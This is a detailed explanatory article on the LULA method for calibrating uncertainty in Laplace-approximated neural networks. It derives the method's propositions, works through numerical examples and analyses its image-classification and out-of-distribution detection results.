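# "Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations" by Agustinus Kristiadi, Matthias Hein and Philipp Hennig (UAI 2021)

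## What problem with neural network uncertainty does the paper address?

A neural network classifier assigns a probability to each of its answers, and these probabilities are often too high, especially on inputs unlike anything in the training data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *Learnable uncertainty under Laplace approximations*, propose a way to fix this in networks that are already trained. Their method, LULA (named after the paper's title), starts from the uncertainty given by a standard statistical method, the Laplace approximation. It adds hidden units, which compute intermediate values in the network, to change that uncertainty without changing the network's predictions. They train the new units to raise the uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

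Kristiadi and colleagues posted the paper on arXiv on 6 October 2020 and a revision on 7 June 2021. It appeared that July at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) and is on pages 344–353 of volume 161 of the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research.

### Why a trained classifier can be confidently wrong

A two-class neural network classifier computes a single score f(x), the logit, for an input x, and the logistic function σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns the score into a probability. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of 10 gives 0.99995. Training adjusts the network's weights until the logits on the training examples are large in magnitude and have the right sign. It doesn't directly constrain the logits anywhere else, so the score for an unfamiliar input depends on how the learned function happens to extrapolate.

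The extension goes badly for ReLU networks, the most common kind. A ReLU network builds its output from the function max(0, z), so it divides the input space into finitely many regions and is a straight-line (affine) function on each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows what happens when an input x is multiplied by a growing number δ. Eventually δx enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. The logit then changes linearly with δ, so unless the slope is exactly zero, it goes to plus or minus infinity and the confidence goes to 1. The theorem covers any number of classes and almost every direction x, under the mild condition that no two classes share the same slope.

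Temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides all logits by one constant, does not help here, because a logit that grows without limit still does so after the division. The theorem assumes an unbounded input space, but image pixels lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore does not apply directly to images, although they did find high-confidence predictions on noise images too.

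### A Gaussian around the trained weights

The Bayesian explanation for this overconfidence is that ordinary training keeps one setting of the weights and ignores the others that fit the data about as well. Many of those settings agree on the training examples but disagree elsewhere, so averaging their predictions should lower confidence where they disagree.

Ordinary training is already half of a Bayesian calculation. It minimises a loss with two parts: a misfit to the data, which for the usual choices equals the negative log-probability of the observed labels, and weight decay, a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² on the size of the weight vector θ. Up to a constant, that penalty is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian density with mean zero and variance 1/λ. So weight decay amounts to a prior belief that the weights are small, and λ is the prior precision. Writing D for the training data,

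L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | f(xᵢ; θ)) − log p(θ) = −log p(θ | D) + constant.

The second equality is Bayes' rule, so the weights that minimise the loss are the most probable weights given the data and the prior. These weights are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, θ_MAP.

The full distribution p(θ | D), the posterior, is out of reach, since normalising it means integrating over every possible setting of the weights. The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian in its place. The idea dates from the eighteenth century, and David MacKay first proposed it for neural networks, as Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues recount in *Laplace Redux* (2021), a survey of the method. One expands the loss to second order around its minimum:

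L(θ) ≈ L(θ_MAP) + ½ (θ − θ_MAP)ᵀ H (θ − θ_MAP).

The first-order term vanishes because the gradient is zero at a minimum. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Since the posterior is proportional to e^(−L(θ)), the quadratic turns into the density of a Gaussian N(θ_MAP, Σ), with mean θ_MAP and covariance Σ = H⁻¹. (Both *Laplace Redux* and the introduction of the LULA paper put a minus sign before this inverse. The minus is right only for the Hessian of the log posterior, which is the loss with its sign flipped.)

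Suppose the network has one weight, and the loss near its minimum is ½h(θ − θ_MAP)². The Laplace approximation then gives the weight a variance of 1/h. If h = 100, the loss rises steeply and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the data determine the weight fairly precisely. The standard deviation grows to 1 when h = 1, because the loss is flatter, and quite different values of the weight remain plausible.

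All of this happens after training and leaves θ_MAP unchanged, which is the method's main appeal. But the Gaussian only describes the posterior near θ_MAP, and the true posterior may have many separate peaks. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) therefore treats the approximation as a "pragmatic, local posterior estimate around one trained solution".

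### From uncertain weights to a less confident answer

To predict, one has to carry the spread in the weights through to the output. The direct way is to draw many weight vectors from the Gaussian, run the network with each and average the resulting probabilities. The other way replaces the network by its tangent in the weights,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_MAP) + J(x)ᵀ(θ − θ_MAP),

where J(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The function stays as nonlinear as before in x. In θ it is now linear, and a linear function of a Gaussian variable is Gaussian, so the logit has mean f(x; θ_MAP) and variance

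v(x) = J(x)ᵀ Σ J(x).

The variance is large when the output at x depends strongly on weights that the data left loose.

What remains is to average σ(f) over this Gaussian. That integral has no exact formula, but the logistic function looks very much like the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian once one rescales the latter by √(π/8) to match the slopes at zero, and for the Gaussian version the integral is known. Switching back to σ at the end gives the probit approximation:

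p(y = 1 | x) ≈ σ( f(x; θ_MAP) / √(1 + πv(x)/8) ).

For a logit of 4 and v = 0, the formula returns the ordinary network's confidence, σ(4) = 0.982. With v = 1, a standard deviation of one full unit, the denominator is 1.18, the effective logit drops to 3.39 and the confidence falls only to 0.967. Confidence falls to 0.858 at v = 10 and 0.653 at v = 100, so a method must produce a large variance to substantially reduce high confidence. The denominator is always positive, so the logit keeps its sign and the predicted class cannot change.

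The formula is also quite accurate. Kristiadi compared it with careful numerical integration over a wide grid of means and variances in the doctoral thesis *Low-Cost Bayesian Methods for Fixing Neural Networks' Overconfidence* (2022), which includes the LULA work. The formula's error never exceeded about 0.018, while averaging 100 random draws of the logit was off by as much as 0.185. For more than two classes, a similar formula shrinks each logit by its own variance.

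### Making the Hessian small enough to use

A network with d weights has a Hessian with d² entries. A layer that connects 256 units to 256 others has 65,536 weights, so its block of the Hessian alone has about 4.3 billion entries. Away from a perfect minimum, the exact Hessian of a deep network can also have negative eigenvalues, and then its inverse is not a valid covariance matrix. Daxberger and colleagues describe the usual substitutes, the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix and the Fisher information matrix, which never have negative eigenvalues and are identical for the common losses. Both are as large as the Hessian, so they need further simplification.

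A diagonal approximation requires the least computation, since it keeps one number per weight and ignores all correlations. *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) uses an intermediate option, which approximates each layer's block as a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one the size of the layer's input and the other the size of its output. For the 256-by-256 layer, this means inverting two matrices with 256 rows each instead of one with 65,536.

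The third option is to apply the Laplace approximation only to the final layer and hold every earlier layer fixed. The earlier layers then compute features φ(x), and the final layer is a linear classifier on those features. Because the classifier is linear in its own weights, the tangent approximation is exact, and J(x) is φ(x) in the two-class case. LULA's image experiments build on this last-layer version, so how much accuracy it loses matters for the whole paper.

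### What a little Bayesian treatment fixed, and where it stopped

The same three authors had answered much of that question a few months earlier. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, went back to the inputs δx that run off to infinity. Far out, the logit grows in proportion to δ. Its standard deviation does too, because the gradient J(δx) also grows in proportion to δ. In the probit formula the two growth rates cancel, and the confidence settles at a limit below 1. For a last-layer Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the limit is at most

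σ( ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min(Σ)) ),

with λ_min(Σ) the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance. The authors proved a similar bound for a Gaussian over all layers, so being Bayesian in the last layer alone is enough to get a guarantee of this type.

Their experiments support this. They trained a network to tell apart two easily confused classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and then tested it on random noise with pixel values multiplied by 100. The ordinary network's average confidence on the noise was 98.9%, and temperature scaling lowered it only to 97.6%. The last-layer Laplace approximation lowered it to 50.6%, close to the 50% of a random guess. But it also lowered average confidence on the real test photographs, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

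A limit below 1 can still be high. If the logit is 2δ and the variance is δ², for example, the confidence approaches 0.96 as δ grows, which satisfies the theorem but isn't useful. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) make this criticism of their own earlier result in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. They say that the bound can be loose, and that the variance would have to grow faster than δ² for the confidence to reach an even split between the classes. In the earlier paper's tables, a last-layer approximation on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, stayed 99.9% confident on noise scaled by 2,000. The theorems also cover only two classes, and the evidence for more than two is experimental.

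For practical purposes, the larger gap is nearer the data. As the authors point out, noise with its pixels multiplied by 100 is no longer an image. A deployed image classifier will instead receive real pictures of the wrong kind, with pixels in the normal range, and a theorem about δ going to infinity is of little help there. On photographs from LSUN, a set of scenes, the ten-class CIFAR-10 network was 74.5% confident on average, and the last-layer approximation reduced this to 57.4%. For a digit classifier given pictures of clothing, confidence fell from 66.3% to 56.0%. Both are improvements, but they remain far above the 10% that total ignorance among ten classes would give. In the LULA paper, Kristiadi and colleagues report the same weakness on a toy problem, where the Laplace approximation can remain overconfident close to the training points.

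### One number to tune

Practitioners could already adjust an overconfident Laplace approximation. The Hessian is the sum of a data term and a prior term, H = H_data + λI, so they could change the prior precision λ in the covariance without changing the trained weights. Lowering λ widens the Gaussian and makes the predictions less confident.

Ritter and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest likelihood on held-out validation data. In the 2020 paper, Kristiadi and colleagues objected that validation data lie close to the training data, so this procedure doesn't test the problematic inputs far from it. They added a second term to the objective that favours high uncertainty on a set of noise images. Empirical Bayes instead picks the λ that makes the training data most probable after averaging over the weights, and needs no validation set.

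*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) shows that empirical Bayes has an oddity of its own. Doubling the weights into a hidden unit of a ReLU network and halving the weights out of it changes the selected precision, even though the network still computes the same function. In Pal and Rai's smallest example, a single hidden unit with both weights equal to 1, their formula gives λ = 0.41 under one simple choice of data and noise level. With weights of 2 and ½, it gives λ = 0.22 for exactly the same predictions.

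However λ is chosen, it is a single number for the whole network. At every input, v(x) decreases as λ increases, so lowering λ to make the network less certain about strange images also makes it at least somewhat less certain about ordinary ones. This is probably why the two-class CIFAR-10 network lost 20 points of confidence on its own test photographs.

Changing λ also has little effect on some inputs. Suppose the data give curvature 99 in one direction of weight space and none in another, and λ = 1. A familiar image whose gradient has length 1 and points along the first direction has variance 1/100. An unfamiliar image whose gradient has length 1 and points along the second has variance 1. Lowering λ to 0.1 raises the second variance to 10 and barely changes the first. This is the desired effect: at a logit of 4, confidence falls to 0.858 on the unfamiliar image and stays at 0.982 on the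 familiar one. But another unfamiliar image may have the same gradient as the familiar one. In a last-layer approximation, this happens when the fixed earlier layers give the two images the same features, up to scale. The new image's variance cannot exceed 1/99 however small λ becomes, so its confidence stays at 0.982. Lowering confidence on this image but not on the familiar one would require a direction in weight space that distinguishes them, and changing λ does not add one.

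## How can added units change the uncertainty but not the prediction?

LULA adds such directions by widening the hidden layers of the trained network. In the original network, hidden layer l multiplies the activations h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ of the layer before it by a weight matrix W⁽ˡ⁾, adds a bias vector b⁽ˡ⁾ and applies an activation function such as ReLU. The input x serves as h⁽⁰⁾, and the output layer L has no activation function. When Kristiadi and colleagues add units to the hidden layers, the matrix W⁽ˡ⁾ needs extra rows for the new units in layer l and extra columns for the new units in layer l − 1. With a semicolon marking a new row of blocks, the enlarged matrix and vector are

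W̃⁽ˡ⁾ = [ W_MAP⁽ˡ⁾, 0 ; Ŵ₁⁽ˡ⁾, Ŵ₂⁽ˡ⁾ ],  b̃⁽ˡ⁾ = [ b_MAP⁽ˡ⁾ ; b̂⁽ˡ⁾ ]

for the hidden layers, and

W̃⁽ᴸ⁾ = [ W_MAP⁽ᴸ⁾, 0 ],  b̃⁽ᴸ⁾ = b_MAP⁽ᴸ⁾

for the output layer.

Each row holds the weights into one unit. The zero block at the top right therefore cuts every connection from an added unit to an original one. The bottom row of blocks feeds the added units: Ŵ₁ connects them to the original units of the previous layer and Ŵ₂ to the added ones. Together with the biases b̂, these blocks make up the free parameters, θ̂. (In the October 2020 version of the paper Ŵ₂ was zero too, so added units could not feed one another.)

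Suppose a network has ten output classes and 256 units in each of its last two hidden layers. Adding 64 units to the last hidden layer adds 640 weights to the output layer, all zero, and 64 × 257 = 16,448 free parameters to the hidden layer.

### Why the prediction stays the same

Kristiadi and colleagues prove in Proposition 1(a) that the enlarged network computes the same function as the original. The proof goes layer by layer. The input has no added units, so the first layer computes the original values W_MAP⁽¹⁾x + b_MAP⁽¹⁾ in its top rows and new values Ŵ₁⁽¹⁾x + b̂⁽¹⁾ below them. The activation function acts on each entry separately, so the result is the original h⁽¹⁾ with a block ĥ⁽¹⁾ of new activations underneath.

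In the second layer, the top rows compute

W_MAP⁽²⁾h⁽¹⁾ + 0 · ĥ⁽¹⁾ + b_MAP⁽²⁾,

which is exactly what they computed before. The bottom rows compute something new, but the next layer again multiplies it by zero on the way to the original units. This repeats up to the output layer, which has only top rows. So f̃(x; θ̃_MAP) = f(x; θ_MAP) at every input x, whatever the values of the free parameters.

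### Zero at the centre, uncertain around it

Take one added unit in the last hidden layer of a two-class network. Call its activation ĥ(x) and its outgoing weight w. The logit is then

f̃(x) = f(x) + w ĥ(x),

and w = 0 at the centre of the Gaussian. But the Laplace approximation treats w like any other weight and gives it a variance s². The term w ĥ(x) then has mean zero and variance s² ĥ(x)². If w is uncorrelated with the other weights, the unit leaves the mean of the logit alone and adds s² ĥ(x)² to its variance.

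The size of s² depends on how sharply the loss curves as w moves away from zero. Each training input xₙ contributes pₙ(1 − pₙ) ĥ(xₙ)² to this curvature, where pₙ is the probability that the network assigns to class 1, and the prior contributes λ. Under a diagonal approximation,

s² = 1 / ( λ + Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ) ĥ(xₙ)² ).

The free parameters determine ĥ, so they determine both the curvature and the added variance. Part (b) of Proposition 1 concerns the same dependence in general form: the gradient of the loss with respect to the added output weights is the gradient at the output times ĥ⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾, which is a nonlinear function of the free parameters. (That gradient need not be zero, so it takes a separate argument to call the enlarged point a MAP estimate.)

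If the Laplace approximation covers all layers, the free parameters are uncertain too. A small change in them alters ĥ(x), but that change is multiplied by w = 0, so the derivative of the output with respect to them is zero. Their uncertainty therefore adds nothing to the linearised variance, although their values still strongly affect it through ĥ(x).

### Can the variance go down?

Proposition 2 shows that added units cannot reduce the output variance under three conditions: the network has a single real-valued output, both the original and the enlarged network use a diagonal Laplace approximation, and the output variance comes from the linearised network. The variance is then a sum with one term per weight, equal to the squared gradient of the output with respect to that weight times the weight's variance. Adding units leaves the existing terms unchanged and adds non-negative ones, so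 the enlarged network's variance ṽ(x) is at least the original variance v(x) at every x.

Kristiadi keeps the restriction to diagonal posteriors in the doctoral thesis. A full covariance would allow correlations between old and new weights, but even a negative correlation can't make the total smaller. The argument below is derived from the paper's formulas and does not appear in the paper.

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, give the inverse of the full Gauss–Newton covariance, which for a prior with precision λ is

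P = Σₙ J(xₙ) Λₙ J(xₙ)ᵀ + λI.

Here Λₙ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's output, which is pₙ(1 − pₙ) for two classes. In the enlarged network, write Ĵ for the gradient with respect to the added zero weights. The free parameters have zero gradient and drop out, which leaves

P̃ = [ P, B ; Bᵀ, D ].

The top-left block is the original P, unchanged, since the added units alter neither the predictions nor the gradients for the original weights. B measures how far the old and new gradients overlap on the training data, and D is the corresponding matrix for the new weights alone. Inverting P̃ block by block gives

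ṽ(x) = J(x)ᵀP⁻¹J(x) + r(x)ᵀS⁻¹r(x),

with r(x) = Ĵ(x) − BᵀP⁻¹J(x) and S = D − BᵀP⁻¹B.

The first term is the original variance v(x). S is positive definite whenever P̃ is, which is always the case for a Gauss–Newton matrix with a positive λ, so the second term cannot be negative. The vector r(x) is the residual when a regularised linear regression, fitted on the training data, predicts the new gradient from the old one. So a unit adds variance only to the extent that its gradient differs from this prediction.

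Adding an exact copy of an existing unit shows how the full covariance differs from a diagonal approximation. Suppose the last layer has one unit, the data give its outgoing weight a curvature of 99, and λ = 1. At an input where the unit's activation is 1, the output variance is 1/100. Adding the copy doubles this to 0.02 under a diagonal approximation. Under the full covariance, the variance rises only to 2/199, or about 0.01005, because the data constrain the sum of the two weights almost as tightly as they constrained the single weight.

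The derivation requires only an unchanged block for the original weights and a positive definite matrix. It therefore also applies to several outputs, where no logit's variance can fall, and to the last-layer Kronecker approximation in the image experiments, as long as the prior still enters as λI. It applies to the exact Hessian too when that is positive definite. For ReLU networks, the Gauss–Newton matrix matches the exact Hessian only within a layer, although *Learning Expressive Priors for Generalization and Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2023) equates the two. The product w ĥ(x) has a nonzero mixed derivative in w and the weights that feed the unit, which the Gauss–Newton matrix omits.

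Keeping the prediction unchanged still depends on linearising the network. Linearisation is exact for a last-layer approximation, but it matters when the Gaussian covers all layers and whole networks are sampled from it, because the free parameters then vary as well. Immer and colleagues argue that the Gauss–Newton covariance belongs to the linearised model and that predictions should use that model. In their experiments, sampling parameters for the original network from the same Gaussian gave much worse predictions.

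At a fixed prior precision λ, LULA units can therefore add output variance but not remove it. If a Laplace approximation already makes a network's predictions on ordinary photographs too uncertain, no choice of the units' free parameters will fix this. One would have to raise λ to reduce the variance, then use the units to add it back where it is useful.

Proposition 1 guarantees only that the prediction at the centre of the Gaussian stays the same. Averaging over the Gaussian also leaves the predicted class unchanged when there are two classes and the probit formula is used, but with more classes it may change, since each logit shrinks according to its own variance. For example, if the two leading logits are 3 and 2.5, and the added variance is 10 for the first and 0 for the second, the first shrinks to 1.35 and the predicted class changes to the second.

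### A worked example

For example, a two-class network with a single input x might have training inputs that are all at or below 2 and a logit of 4 at x = 5, far outside the data. With λ = 1, if the Laplace approximation gives this logit a variance of 1, the probit formula returns a confidence of 0.967.

Now we add the unit ReLU(x − 2). It outputs zero on every training input, so the data contribute no curvature and its outgoing weight keeps the prior variance of 1. At x = 5 the unit outputs 3 and adds 3² × 1 = 9 to the variance, which brings the total to 10 and lowers the confidence to 0.858. The variance and confidence stay the same for x ≤ 2, where the unit outputs zero.

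A unit that also outputs 3 at x = 5 but responds to the training data adds less variance. Suppose it outputs 1 on 32 training inputs that lie on the decision boundary, where p(1 − p) = 1/4, and the other training inputs add nothing to the curvature. The data curvature is then 32 × 1/4 = 8. Adding the prior precision of 1 gives 9, so the outgoing weight has a variance of 1/9. Under a diagonal posterior, the unit adds 3² × 1/9 = 1 to the output variance.

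| Added unit | Data curvature of its outgoing weight | Variance added at x = 5 | Confidence at x = 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 0 | 0.967 |
| ReLU(x − 2), zero on the data | 0 | 9 | 0.858 |
| Unit active on the data | 8 | 1 | 0.952 |

For ReLU(x − 2), the full covariance also gives 9, because the unit is inactive on the training data and so doesn't overlap with the other features there. For the unit that is active on the data, the result would depend on how similar it is to the existing features.

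The free parameters control where the extra uncertainty begins and how fast it grows. ReLU(2(x − 2)) has the same threshold, x = 2, but outputs 6 at x = 5, which adds 36 to the variance and lowers the confidence to 0.734. ReLU(x − 4) stays at zero until x = 4, so it adds only 1 to the variance at x = 5.

The curvature doesn't always prevent an added unit from increasing the uncertainty on training data. A training input with a logit of 7 has p(1 − p) of only about 0.0009. If a unit outputs 3 on that input and zero on all the others, the data curvature is 0.008, and the unit adds about 8.9 to the logit's variance on that input. Even if the logit has no other variance, confidence falls from 0.999 to 0.964. A thousand such inputs would greatly reduce the weight's variance, but a few barely change it.

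Kristiadi and colleagues use the same effect in their infinite-feature paper, but without training the units. They place ReLU functions at regular intervals, facing away from the data, and give the outgoing weights a Gaussian prior with mean zero. With infinitely many functions, the variance along one dimension is negligible near the data but grows with the cube of the distance, which is fast enough to bring confidence down to an even split far away. A finite set of LULA units adds variance that grows only with the square of the distance, so it doesn't guarantee that confidence falls this far. Training the LULA units does, however, give some control over the region near the data.

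### Training the units

The example suggests what to look for: units that output little on familiar inputs and a lot on unfamiliar ones. Kristiadi and colleagues express this through the entropy H of the averaged prediction, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. They take a set D_in of ordinary inputs, in practice the validation set, and a set D_out of outliers, and minimise

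L_LULA = (1/|D_in|) Σ_{x in D_in} H[p(y | x, D)] − (1/|D_out|) Σ_{x in D_out} H[p(y | x, D)]

over the free parameters only. In the worked example, the entropy at x = 5 is 0.144 without added units. ReLU(x − 2) raises it to 0.408, and the unit active on the data raises it to 0.192. If x = 5 is the only outlier, ReLU(x − 2) lowers the loss by 0.264 and costs nothing on the data.

Without the first term, the loss would not penalise uncertainty about ordinary inputs, and Kristiadi warns in the thesis that training could then end in the trivial solution of maximum uncertainty everywhere. The data curvature limits how much variance a unit can add on inputs like the training data, but that limit can be loose, as it is for the input with a logit of 7. The first term penalises the uncertainty directly. Since the units can only add variance, in a two-class network the first term can at best reduce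 the entropy on ordinary inputs to that of the plain Laplace approximation.

Kristiadi also writes that the negative log-likelihood of the correct labels would serve equally well as the first term, because the predictions do not change. That seems slightly too strong, because greater uncertainty about a misclassified image can lower the negative log-likelihood while raising the entropy term. Suppose the network gives a logit of 4 to the wrong class on a validation image. Raising the variance from 1 to 10 cuts the negative log-likelihood from 3.42 to 1.95, but it raises the entropy from 0.144 to 0.408.

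The October 2020 version of the paper used output variance instead of entropy in the loss. Variance has no upper limit, so scaling up a unit that responds only to outliers can keep lowering that loss. The entropy of k classes never exceeds log k. The paper still uses variance for the toy regression problem because the entropy of a continuous output has no lower limit, while variance cannot fall below zero.

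Ordinary training could not find useful free parameters, because the network's output doesn't depend on them and the data misfit therefore gives them no gradient. They receive a gradient from L_LULA because its predictions depend on the covariance, and the covariance depends on them. Algorithm 1 in the paper runs as follows:

1. Add the units to the trained network and draw their free parameters at random, for example from independent Gaussians.
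2. Compute a Laplace approximation around the current weights.
3. Use it to compute L_LULA on D_in and D_out.
4. Differentiate the loss, and set to zero every entry of the gradient that does not belong to a free parameter.
5. Take a gradient step and return to step 2, until the chosen number of epochs is over.
6. Compute the final Laplace approximation.

Step 4, gradient masking, holds the original weights and the zero blocks fixed, so Proposition 1(a) still applies after training. Kristiadi describes the procedure as searching, among weight settings that all compute the same function, for one where the loss has a more useful curvature. The code released with the paper, *LULA* (Kristiadi, 2021), has separate modules for adding the units and for training them.

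Step 2 takes the most computation, because a proper covariance requires a pass over the whole dataset and the free parameters change at every training update. The method therefore substitutes a diagonal Fisher matrix estimated from a single minibatch. This matrix consists of squared gradients, so training has to differentiate through derivatives, which standard deep learning libraries can do. After training, one can compute a different Laplace approximation for the predictions, such as a Kronecker-factored one.

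This shortcut can distort training. If a unit is inactive on the minibatch but active on other training inputs, its outgoing weight will appear more uncertain than it is. The diagonal matrix also ignores overlap between units, so with it the copied unit above would appear to double the variance, when the full covariance gives an increase of half a percent. The propositions don't guarantee that units trained with the diagonal matrix remain useful with the more accurate one, and the authors rely on their image experiments to justify the substitution.

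Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig also check that the training is necessary. In an appendix, they plot the uncertainty on a toy dataset for a standard Laplace approximation, for the same network with untrained LULA units, and for the network after LULA training. The untrained units increase the uncertainty, as Proposition 2 implies, but the increase matches the data poorly. One would expect this because the random free parameters make some units active on the training inputs and others active in arbitrary places outside them. After training, they find the uncertainty better calibrated on both the data and the outliers.

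## What did the experiments show?

For their main tests, Kristiadi and colleagues moved from toy data to image classification. They trained a WideResNet-16-4, a convolutional network with 16 layers and four times the basic width, on each of four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). They set aside 2,000 images from each test set for validation and trained the LULA units on those for ten epochs. The outliers came from a downscaled version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They added all the units to the last hidden layer, tried 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 units, and kept the number with the lowest LULA loss on the validation images.

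The authors then tested each network on six OOD test sets. For the CIFAR-10 network, these were SVHN, CIFAR-100, LSUN scenes, pictures of clothing and two kinds of noise. Uniform noise gives every pixel a random value. The authors made smoothed noise by shuffling the pixels of real test images, blurring the result and rescaling its contrast. The test sets for the MNIST network were the same two kinds of noise, handwritten letters, Japanese characters, pictures of clothing and greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs.

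### The measures and the baselines

MMC is the average probability that a network gives to its top class for each image in a dataset. It should be low on OOD images and match the network's accuracy on ordinary ones.

FPR95 measures how well confidence separates ordinary test images from OOD images. It is the share of OOD images that pass a confidence threshold set so that 95% of ordinary test images pass. Only the ranking of images by confidence matters, so a network can be far too confident on OOD images and still score well. For example, the plain MNIST network is 99.4% confident on smoothed noise, but its FPR95 there is 0.1% because its confidence on nearly all digits is slightly higher.

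Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy on ordinary images. Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by each bin's share of the images.

The simplest baseline is the MAP network, with or without temperature scaling. A deep ensemble (DE) averages the predictions of five separately trained networks. The plain Laplace approximation (LA) covers the last layer, with a Kronecker-factored Hessian and a prior precision λ taken from the weight decay. LLLA is the same approximation with λ tuned on outliers. Outlier exposure (OE) uses outliers to train the network itself, and the authors then added a last-layer Laplace approximation. LLLA and OE used the same ImageNet outliers as LULA.

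The paper's averages and spreads come from five prediction runs, without retraining the network between them. A small spread is therefore not evidence that a result would hold if the network were retrained.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over the six OOD test sets. Lower is better.

| Method | Uses outliers | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
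| MAP | no | 5.0 | 25.9 | 53.1 | 80.1 |
| MAP, temperature-scaled | no | 5.0 | 25.6 | 47.0 | 77.1 |
| DE | no | 4.2 | 11.9 | 47.6 | 59.3 |
| LA | no | 4.9 | 25.5 | 48.5 | 78.3 |
| LA-LULA | yes | 5.8 | 21.1 | 39.5 | 71.9 |
| LLLA | yes | 5.8 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 75.4 |
| LLLA-LULA | yes | 4.5 | 19.4 | 22.9 | 68.4 |
| OE | yes | 5.5 | 1.7 | 27.4 | 59.6 |
| OE-LULA | yes | 5.1 | 1.7 | 26.7 | 58.5 |

Adding LULA units to the plain Laplace approximation improved detection on three datasets and made it slightly worse on MNIST. The largest gain was nine points, on CIFAR-10. But these averages hide a lot, and the appendix has the separate results for each OOD test set:

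| OOD test set | CIFAR-10: LA | CIFAR-10: LA-LULA | CIFAR-100: LA | CIFAR-100: LA-LULA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SVHN | 38.9 | 37.6 | 73.3 | 68.8 |
| LSUN | 50.9 | 48.9 | 82.4 | 82.1 |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 59.7 | 58.7 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Clothing | 39.0 | 36.3 | 70.6 | 69.1 |
| Uniform noise | 73.9 | 31.3 | 89.1 | 71.2 |
| Smoothed noise | 28.9 | 24.3 | 71.6 | 57.1 |

Nearly four fifths of the CIFAR-10 gain comes from uniform noise. Without that test set, the average falls only from about 43.5% to 41.2%. For CIFAR-100, the two noise sets together account for most of the gain, and without them the average falls from about 77.3% to 75.7%. This is a bit disappointing, since LULA was meant to help Laplace approximations with real pictures of kinds the network wasn't trained on, and noise is easy to recognise by other means.

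It is also odd because the units were trained on photographs, not noise. One possible reason is that the earlier layers give CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 photographs much the same features, so a unit that responds to one also responds to the other. Noise probably produces more unusual features, which a unit could pick out more easily.

The SVHN results are better evidence for the method. On the four OOD sets of real images, average FPR95 fell from 26.1% to 23.3%, and it fell by three to four points on each set except clothing. These sets mostly contain photographs of scenes and objects, like the ImageNet outliers, while SVHN contains only house numbers.

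The worse score on MNIST comes entirely from smoothed noise, where FPR95 rose from 0.1% to 9.4%. FPR95 fell or stayed the same on the other five sets. Average confidence on the smoothed noise dropped from 99.4% to 85.6%, but confidence separated the noise from the digits less well than before.

### The units or the outliers?

LA-LULA differs from LA in both its extra units and its use of outliers, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the units. Comparing LLLA with LLLA-LULA is a fairer test, since both use the outliers and only LLLA-LULA has the extra units.

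On CIFAR-10, the gain from LULA shrank to less than a point once λ was tuned. FPR95 fell from 23.7% to 22.9%, with spreads of 0.5 and 0.8 over the prediction runs. LULA helped on LSUN, CIFAR-100 and clothing but hurt slightly on SVHN and both noise sets. Tuning λ had already reduced FPR95 to 0.1% on uniform noise, where the LULA units had helped LA most, which left almost no room for improvement.

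The gain on CIFAR-100 is larger, with the average over all six sets falling from 75.4% to 68.4%, but it again comes mostly from noise. On the four sets of real images, the average fell only from about 76.4% to 74.8%. SVHN is again the exception, because its average on real images fell from 25.8% to 22.3%, a larger drop than in its six-set average.

On CIFAR-10, tuning one number, λ, in LLLA also worked better than training thousands of free parameters in LA-LULA. LLLA scored 23.7% and LA-LULA 39.5%, where lower is better. Noise doesn't explain this difference. With SVHN images as the out-of-distribution data, the scores were 19.6% and 37.6%. LA-LULA keeps the λ from the weight decay, so on this dataset its untuned λ was probably a bigger handicap than LLLA's lack of new directions in weight space. However, the tuning left LLLA underconfident on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Its average confidence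 was 90.6%, although the network classifies 95.0% of them correctly.

The two methods were closer on the other datasets. They tied on MNIST, and LA-LULA did better by about a point on SVHN and 3.5 points on CIFAR-100.

### Against ensembles and outlier exposure

The deep ensemble detected OOD images better than LA-LULA on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-100, although it used no outlier data. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble was stronger in general but point to CIFAR-10, where LA-LULA had a lower average FPR95 (39.5% against 47.6%). That advantage depends on the uniform noise test set, on which the ensemble failed almost completely, with an FPR95 of 99.9%. Without that set, the ensemble's average is 37.2% and LA-LULA's is 41.2%. LLLA-LULA beats the ensemble on CIFAR-10 with or without uniform noise, but so does LLLA alone.

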